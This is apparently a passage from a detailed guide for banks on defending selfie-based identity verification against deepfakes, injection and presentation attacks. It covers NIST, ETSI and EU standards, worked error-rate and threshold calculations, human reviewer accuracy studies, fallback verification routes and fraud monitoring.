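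The service must test its image analysis on both forged and genuine media to establish its error rates. It must record which kinds of forgery it tested and what share of each the software missed, and give that record on request to organisations that rely on the service. This is probably the most useful clause for a buyer, because most marketing material omits this information. A bank that isn't bound by NIST's rules can write the same requirement into its contract.

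The section names no test standard. iProov states that the new guidelines refer to CEN/TS 18099, but the injection clauses do not require a test under it. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* also lists active and passive liveness checks among the defences against injection, but the only test the rules require for a liveness check is the one in ISO/IEC 30107-3, which involves no injection. A service could therefore meet every numerical limit in the table without anyone having measured how often an injected video gets through.

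A certificate may also refer to the older edition of NIST's guidelines. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against those guidelines, published its criteria for the new identity proofing rules in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that older certificates remain valid and that holders need not switch until their next three-yearly assessment. Some services will therefore hold valid Revision 3 certificates for years, although that edition had no requirements for injection detection.

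### European and British rules

*Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (TS 119 461, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, sets out how providers of digital certificates and signatures should check identity. It covers checks in person, by live video with staff, and without staff. It requires testing and documented evidence for injection detection, and relies on CEN/TS 18099 for the test.

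How strict the requirements are depends on the level of identity proofing. For the "Extended" level, a provider needs High certification for injection detection and an equivalent assessment for presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*. Providers need this level to issue credentials to the EU's digital identity wallets or to offer qualified electronic signatures, which have special legal standing.

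*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes TS 119 461 the reference standard for verifying the identity of people who receive qualified certificates or attestations. The regulation is in force but applies only from 19 August 2027. It doesn't cover a bank that simply opens an account, but such a bank could benefit indirectly because the same suppliers serve both markets and many will seek certification.

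No European rule yet requires the camera itself to prove where a picture came from. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics told Biometric Update that signing images in the camera's firmware is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon.

The UK's Home Office, science and technology department and Alan Turing Institute organised a Deepfake Detection Challenge for 2026 with the government's Accelerated Capability Environment. Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new deepfake detection challenge* describes benchmark tests and a live hacking event planned for January 2026, with the organisers sharing effective approaches with public bodies and companies. The challenge covers deepfakes generally, so a bank would still need to test a detector that did well in it on compressed selfies from the bank's own app.

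## Setting thresholds and combining the checks

The share of a check's alarms that are correct depends on both the error rates in its test report and how common attackers are among applicants. A bank needs to know that share to decide whether an alarm should lead to a rejection, an extra step or no action.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 attempts, of which 1,000 (1%) are attacks. The table compares two checks. The virtual-camera test by Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, at its most lenient published setting, misses 10% of attacks and rejects 14.6% of genuine users. Paravision's liveness check missed 1.7% of attacks in the DHS rally and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, rounded up here to 0.5%.

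| Attacks among attempts | Check | Attacks caught | Genuine users flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Camera test | 900 | 14,454 | 5.9% |
| 1% | Liveness check | 983 | 495 | 67% |
| 0.1% | Camera test | 90 | 14,585 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | Liveness check | 98 | 500 | 16% |

The table gives the camera test's rates on injected video and the liveness check's rates on false faces presented to a camera. Neither pair of rates measures how that check would perform on the other type of attack, so the table doesn't show that the liveness check is better.

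When attacks are ten times rarer, both checks catch a tenth as many but flag about as many honest people as before. The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds that an alarm is right = (attacks ÷ genuine attempts) × (share of attacks caught ÷ share of genuine users rejected)

With 1% attacks, the first factor, the ratio of attacks to genuine attempts, is 1/99. The second, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, is 0.9 ÷ 0.146 = 6.2 for the camera test and 0.983 ÷ 0.005 = 197 for the liveness check. Because the first factor depends on the bank's traffic rather than the check, a supplier's claim that most of its alarms are right holds only for customers with a similar attack rate.

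That rate can change overnight. Persona (2026), an identity verification company, analysed over 27 million fraudulent selfies and reported that some fraud rings use bots or AI to launch hundreds of thousands of attacks. If one ring added 10,000 attacks to the bank's 100,000 attempts, the share of the camera test's alarms that are correct would rise from 6% to 41% without any change to the test.

### Choosing a threshold

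For morph detectors, Ngan and Grother suggest setting the threshold so that the review team can handle each day's false alarms. If a bank with 10,000 attempts a day can review 150 cases, the liveness check would produce about 148 alarms, just within that limit, while the camera test would produce more than 1,500.

Capacity determines how many alarms a bank can handle, but not what it should do with each one. For that it has to compare costs. Suppose a successful attack costs $5,000, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant costs $500 in lost business, and sending someone through an extra step costs $10. If p is the probability that a flagged attempt is an attack, rejection pays when

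p × 5,000 > (1 − p) × 500

which means when p is above 9.1%. If the extra step always stops the attacker, it pays when p is above 0.2%. With 1% attacks, a liveness alarm (67%) justifies rejection and a camera alarm (5.9%) justifies only the extra step. An extra step that stops half of the attackers needs a probability of at least 0.4%.

The costs also depend on what the applicant wants. According to Persona, high-quality AI selfies and injection attacks tend to appear when the target is valuable, so a bank has reason to use a stricter threshold for a large loan than for a basic account.

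### Two checks on one attempt

If the two checks' errors were independent, 10% × 1.7% = 0.17% of attacks would pass both, or about two of the 1,000. About 15% of honest users would fail at least one, since 1 − 0.854 × 0.995 = 0.150.

Without independence, the separate miss rates m₁ and m₂ give only a range for the share of attacks that pass both:

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ share that passes both ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

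Here, between 0% and 1.7% of attacks could pass both checks, so up to 17 in every 1,000 could get through, ten times as many as independence predicts. Between 14.6% and 15.1% of honest users would fail at least one check. The bank therefore knows quite precisely how many honest users the two checks would reject, but not how much protection the second check adds.

The checks often miss the same attacks because one person prepares the whole attack. A fraudster who has paid for a virtual camera that responds like a real one has probably also paid for a good face swap, so the attacks that pass the camera test may also contain the most convincing video.

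The 0.17% figure also depends on a liveness miss rate that doesn't apply to injected video. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on prints and replays missed 91.7% of face swaps from an unfamiliar collection. The camera test, by contrast, shouldn't help against someone who holds a printed photograph up to an ordinary phone. The camera is real, so the test should flag the attacker no more often than it flags an honest user, which is 14.6% of the time.

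Persona found that the vast majority of selfie fraud attempts were fairly simple presentation attacks. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks are of that kind and the other 100 are injected face swaps.

| Kind of attack | Attempts | Pass the camera test | Pass the liveness check | Pass both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | 900 | 85.4% | 1.7% | 13 |
| Injected face swap | 100 | 10% | 91.7% | 9 |

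That makes 22 successful attacks instead of two. Injected swaps are a tenth of the attempts but about two-fifths of the successes. Even if the errors within each kind of attack overlapped as much as possible, only about 25 attacks would pass.

But the bound of 25 holds only while fraudsters use the same mix of attacks as the tests. Once someone sells a tool that beats both checks, buyers will stop using the attacks that fail, and the share that passes could approach 100%. The bank can't rule this out from the separate error rates, so it has to attack the whole system and count what gets through.

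Checks that don't rely on the video are harder to beat with a better fake. NIST requires services to check death records, and recommends checking whether a phone number has recently moved to a new SIM card or device, how long the phone account has existed, and whether the mailing address is a known virtual post office box. An impersonator with malware on the victim's phone could still pass the phone checks.

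### Rejecting, scoring or sending people elsewhere

The next table sorts the same 100,000 attempts by which alarms they set off. It assumes that the checks' errors are independent among genuine users and within each kind of attack.

| Alarms | Attacks | Genuine users | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 137 | 72 | 65% |
| Liveness check only | 756 | 423 | 64% |
| Camera test only | 85 | 14,382 | 0.6% |
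| Neither | 22 | 84,123 | 0.03% |

A bank could reject anyone who triggers either alarm, reject only people who trigger both, or treat the two alarms differently. For the last option, suppose the bank rejects anyone who triggers the liveness alarm and sends anyone who triggers only the camera alarm to a second step, which stops 80% of the attackers and 2% of the honest people who reach it.

| Rule | Attacks accepted | Genuine users turned away | Genuine users given a second step |
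|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on any alarm | 22 | 14,877 | 0 |
| Reject only on both alarms | 863 | 72 | 0 |
| Reject on a liveness alarm, second step for a camera alarm alone | 39 | 783 | 14,382 |

The third rule accepts 17 more attacks than the first but rejects about 14,000 fewer honest applicants. A bank would rarely choose either of the other two rules. However, the third is practical only if the second step is quick, because one in seven honest applicants has to take it.

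Joint scoring keeps information that is lost when each check gives only a yes-or-no alarm. Suppose 1% of attempts are attacks, and one attempt has a liveness score that is eight times as common among attacks as among genuine users and a camera response that is five times as common. The liveness score alone gives a 7.5% chance of an attack and the camera response alone gives 4.8%, both below the 9.1% needed for rejection. If the signals are independent, together they give odds of 40 to 99, or a 29% chance, which is above the threshold. The phone-motion signal that Rantahalvari and colleagues describe as auxiliary suits this method because it is too weak to reject anyone by itself.

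Multiplying this way counts the same evidence twice if the signals are related. Poor light, for instance, can worsen both the liveness and deepfake detector scores. A model trained on past cases can learn how much the signals overlap, but it needs many confirmed attacks of each kind. A joint score can also let a strong result on one check cancel an alarm on another. Since a good face swap produces a good match, a high match score should never make up for signs of forgery. The bank should also refuse a selfie with an invalid signature or an old challenge, whatever its other scores.

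Adding a check increases the number of honest people turned away. In an example about airport gates, Ngan and Grother say an operator could offset this by loosening the face matcher slightly, which may admit more impostors. That would be a bad choice for a bank whose only automated defence against a thief filming his own face is the face matcher.

### How well people judge the doubtful cases

Many services send doubtful cases to staff. ANSSI and BSI (2023), the French and German cybersecurity agencies, advise capturing video good enough for both AI and human operators. At the time, they recommended a resolution of at least 720p.

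Human reviewers' tasks include judging whether the selfie and the document show the same person. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 untrained people on pairs of different faces that commercial face matchers had accepted as the same person. Each participant judged nine of these false matches and three genuine pairs, all from one of four matchers. With the matcher at a lenient setting, with a false match rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, participants wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At a strict setting, between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%. Participants' error rate at the strict setting varied nearly twofold between matchers that were about equally accurate.

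At the strictest setting, detection fell from about 91% to 79%, so the error rate more than doubled. The researchers mistakenly write that detection itself fell by more than half. A strict matcher still leaves the bank better off. Moving from one false match in 1,000 to one in 100,000 gives reviewers 100 times fewer false matches. They miss about 2.5 times as large a share of these, so roughly 40 times fewer get past both the matcher and the reviewers.

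Participants recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs as the same person, counting "not sure" as a no. The researchers had picked the hardest genuine and non-matching pairs, so people should do better on ordinary cases. But the participants didn't know the matcher's verdict, which a bank's reviewers usually see and may follow. The non-matching pairs were photographs of real lookalikes, so the study didn't test whether people can spot face swaps.

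Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, asked 524 people to tell real photographs from fully synthetic faces. Half then received general training, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions covering all five generators. The rest received a shorter version covering only the generator they were tested on. The table shows accuracy on single images, half of which were fake.

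| Generator | Before general training | After | Before specific training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

Faces from the oldest generator were the hardest to spot, probably because newer generators often make faces that look too perfect. General training made people worse at recognising Stable Diffusion's faces, so a bank that trains its reviewers on a list of typical flaws should test them afterwards. Training on specific generators works better, but the bank needs to know which ones its attackers use, and confirmed fraud cases can help identify them. The 342 participants who returned after five months had kept their gains,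 with no significant fall in accuracy.

Participants did better when they had to pick the real face from a pair of one real and one fake. That doesn't show that putting the document portrait next to the selfie helps, because choosing between two images is easier than judging one. Someone who is right on 73% of single images should be right on about 80% of pairs with no extra skill, and the measured figure for GRAM-HD was 79%.

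Professionals also find it difficult to tell whether a photograph is a morph. In the University of Reading's *Man vs Machine*, border guards who saw a document photograph beside a trusted live picture were right 64.7% of the time, and face comparison experts 72.6%. Guessing would give 50%. Both groups did worse with the document photograph alone. The most senior document examiners scored about eight percentage points higher than their first-level colleagues, and seeing more morphs during the experiment helped only a little.

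A bank could instead hire super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability to recognise faces. They beat ordinary participants at spotting altered passport photographs in *The super‐recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces* (Davis, Robertson and colleagues, 2025). *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 283 of them with 381 other people and found that they also did better on synthetic faces. But the advantage can be small. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* reports that super-recognisers scored 57% on AI-generated faces, about 7% better than motivated controls, and improved when the researchers combined the answers of small groups. Biometric Update's *Super-recognizers can’t help with deepfakes, but deepfakes can help with algorithms* summarises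 a talk by the face-recognition researcher Meike Ramon, who said they did no better than other people on deepfake videos. Slower answers were also less accurate.

The best argument for using both people and software is that they make different mistakes. In a study covered by Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, about 2,200 people did no better than chance on still faces, while two algorithms scored about 97% and 79%. People did better than the algorithms on videos. *Conditional face image manipulation detection* (Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of more than 15,000 people who were about as accurate as leading detectors on deepfake videos but were wrong about different ones. The University of Reading also reports that combining the judgments of examiners and algorithms can work better than using either alone.

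Even so, reviewers can't resolve the camera test's alarms from the images alone. Suppose they correctly judge 64.7% of attackers and 64.7% of honest people. Of the 14,467 attempts with only a camera alarm, they would approve 30 of the 85 attacks and reject about 5,100 honest people. They need evidence that the software didn't use, such as other applications from the same device, the issuer's own photograph, or a new selfie taken by another route.

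NIST requires services to train staff who compare faces and to test them every year. The training must cover telling apart relatives, twins and people who look alike. NIST also requires controls against collusion, since a dishonest reviewer can approve any fake. When a search suggests that an applicant's face is already in the records under another name, a person must confirm the result before the service refuses enrolment, because the two people may be twins.

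### Unequal errors and appeals

Suppose the liveness check rejects 1.5% of honest people in a group that makes up a fifth of applicants, and 0.25% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but 297 of the 495 people wrongly flagged come from that group.

Since NIST requires one fixed threshold for everybody, the bank can't solve this by loosening it for the affected group. It can improve the lighting instructions, change supplier, or offer a second check that fails for different reasons. Repeating the same check helps less. If failures were independent, a second attempt at the camera test would reduce rejections from 14.6% to 2.1%, but an applicant using the same phone will often get the same result. An old phone can also take blurred video, respond slowly and fail device attestation, so each added check may reject many of the same people.

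People who fail a check need a way to challenge the decision. NIST requires a complaints process that is easy to find and use, and tells services to assess whether it resolves problems. NIST also recommends offering a trusted referee to people who fail an automated fraud check. The referee must receive a summary of the failures, so that the second decision takes them into account.

Explaining a rejection in detail can help an attacker fix the flaw that caused it. NIST requires services to prevent failed applicants from learning which of their personal details were right. A bank could apply the same idea to the face check by giving everyone who fails the same advice on light and camera position and the same list of other ways to verify their identity, without naming the check they failed.

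### Routes that don't depend on the selfie

A second route has to be about as hard to deceive as the first. NIST rules out questions about personal history as a way of verifying identity, but accepts several methods that use no face image:

- The applicant returns a code that the service sent to a postal address or phone number on record. A code by text message may last at most ten minutes, and one by post within the contiguous United States 21 days.
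- The applicant logs in to an existing account, such as one at another bank.
- The applicant reports the amount of a small payment that the service made to an account in their name.

Text messages and letters have different weaknesses. Malware on the victim's phone can read a text message but not a letter, while somebody who shares the victim's home can open the letter.

Reading a document's chip makes bulk attacks harder, because many bulk attackers have only a picture of the document. The man who defrauded ABN AMRO used copies that people had sent him, which have no chip. NIST reserves its highest class of identity evidence for documents whose data the issuer has digitally signed. But a thief with a stolen passport has the real chip, so the bank still has to check the face. It also needs an alternative for people whose document has no chip or whose phone can't read it.

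For an in-person appointment, the bank has to connect the visitor to the online application. NIST describes a "continuation code" for this, a random single-use secret that the applicant can write down or print. Staff at the counter can then take the photograph themselves, which removes the injection route. Referees also learn to look for signs of distress, confusion or coercion, so they may notice a customer whom a fraudster has talked into completing the check.

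### Finding the attacks that got through

The 22 attacks that set off no alarm are among more than 84,000 accepted applicants. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one by picking accounts at random, the bank would have to investigate about 11,000 of them. It will learn more from the victims. NIST requires the service to tell people at a validated address that someone has verified their identity, to explain how to dispute it, and to give victims of fraud a way to report it. A notice sent to an email address or phone number that the fraudster supplied would not reach the victim.

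Comparing two ways of finding fraud also gives an estimate of how much both have missed. Suppose victims report 20 fraudulent accounts, and a search for shared faces and devices finds 15, of which victims had reported six, or 40%. If victims reported the same share of all fraudulent accounts, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The bank has found 29, so about 21 remain. The true number is higher if the same accounts are easy to find both ways. It may also be higher because fraudsters rotate emulators and internet addresses to avoid such searches, as the World Economic Forum describes, so the search should compare faces as well as devices.

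For each attempt, the log should hold every score, the software versions, the thresholds in force, the final decision and any fraud discovered later. Without the versions, the bank can't tell whether an attack got through because it used a new kind of fake or because an update had weakened a check. Fraud takes months to surface, so accounts opened last month will look cleaner than last year's. A fair comparison uses accounts at the same age, for example six months after opening.

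Deliberately attacking the system gives an answer sooner. NIST recommends periodic independent tests such as red-team exercises, in which hired testers attack the service as fraudsters would. The World Economic Forum also tells fraud teams to stress-test their verification systems regularly. Testing the complete system measures the share of attacks that pass all the checks together, which can't be worked out from the suppliers' separate rates. The team should try each kind of attack on the threat list and test the second routes too, since a fake that fails in the app may succeed on a video call with staff.

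### Signs of decline and updates

Detectors miss more fakes when fraudsters adopt generators that the training data didn't cover. A drop in alarms can therefore mean that the detector is failing or that there are fewer attacks.

| Change | Possible cause | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake alarms fall while device alarms stay level | A new generator gets past the detector | Run the detector on recently confirmed fakes |
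| Rejections rise on one phone model or browser | An update changed the camera or the compression | Compare scores on that model before and after the update |
| Reviewers overturn more alarms | Attacks have become rarer, or fakes now fool the reviewers | Follow the approved accounts and test reviewers with known fakes |
| Confirmed fraud rises among accounts of the same age | The checks miss more attacks | Sort the cases by kind of attack and software version |

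At 10,000 attempts a day, the liveness check in the example raises about 148 alarms. If attempts were independent, the daily number would typically vary by about 12, so 155 alarms could easily be chance, but 200 would need an explanation. Real numbers vary more because attacks come in bursts. A bank can tell a burst from a fault by checking whether the extra alarms share devices, faces or internet addresses.

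Once the bank has confirmed a new kind of fake, the supplier can add examples to the old training data. The most valuable examples are fakes that the system missed and that were discovered later, because retraining only on attacks it caught mostly improves it on fakes it already recognises. All the fakes from one fraud ring should go into either training or testing, not both, so that the test score isn't inflated.

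A new version of the detector may score images on a different scale, so the old threshold can produce quite different error rates. Before switching, the bank can run both versions on the same traffic for a few weeks, set the new threshold using recent genuine selfies from each group of customers, and check that the new version still catches the old attacks. The bank can do this only if it knows an update is coming. NIST requires verification services to document how they tell the organisations that rely on them about changes of supplier or biometric algorithm, and a bank can ask for the same notice in its contract.
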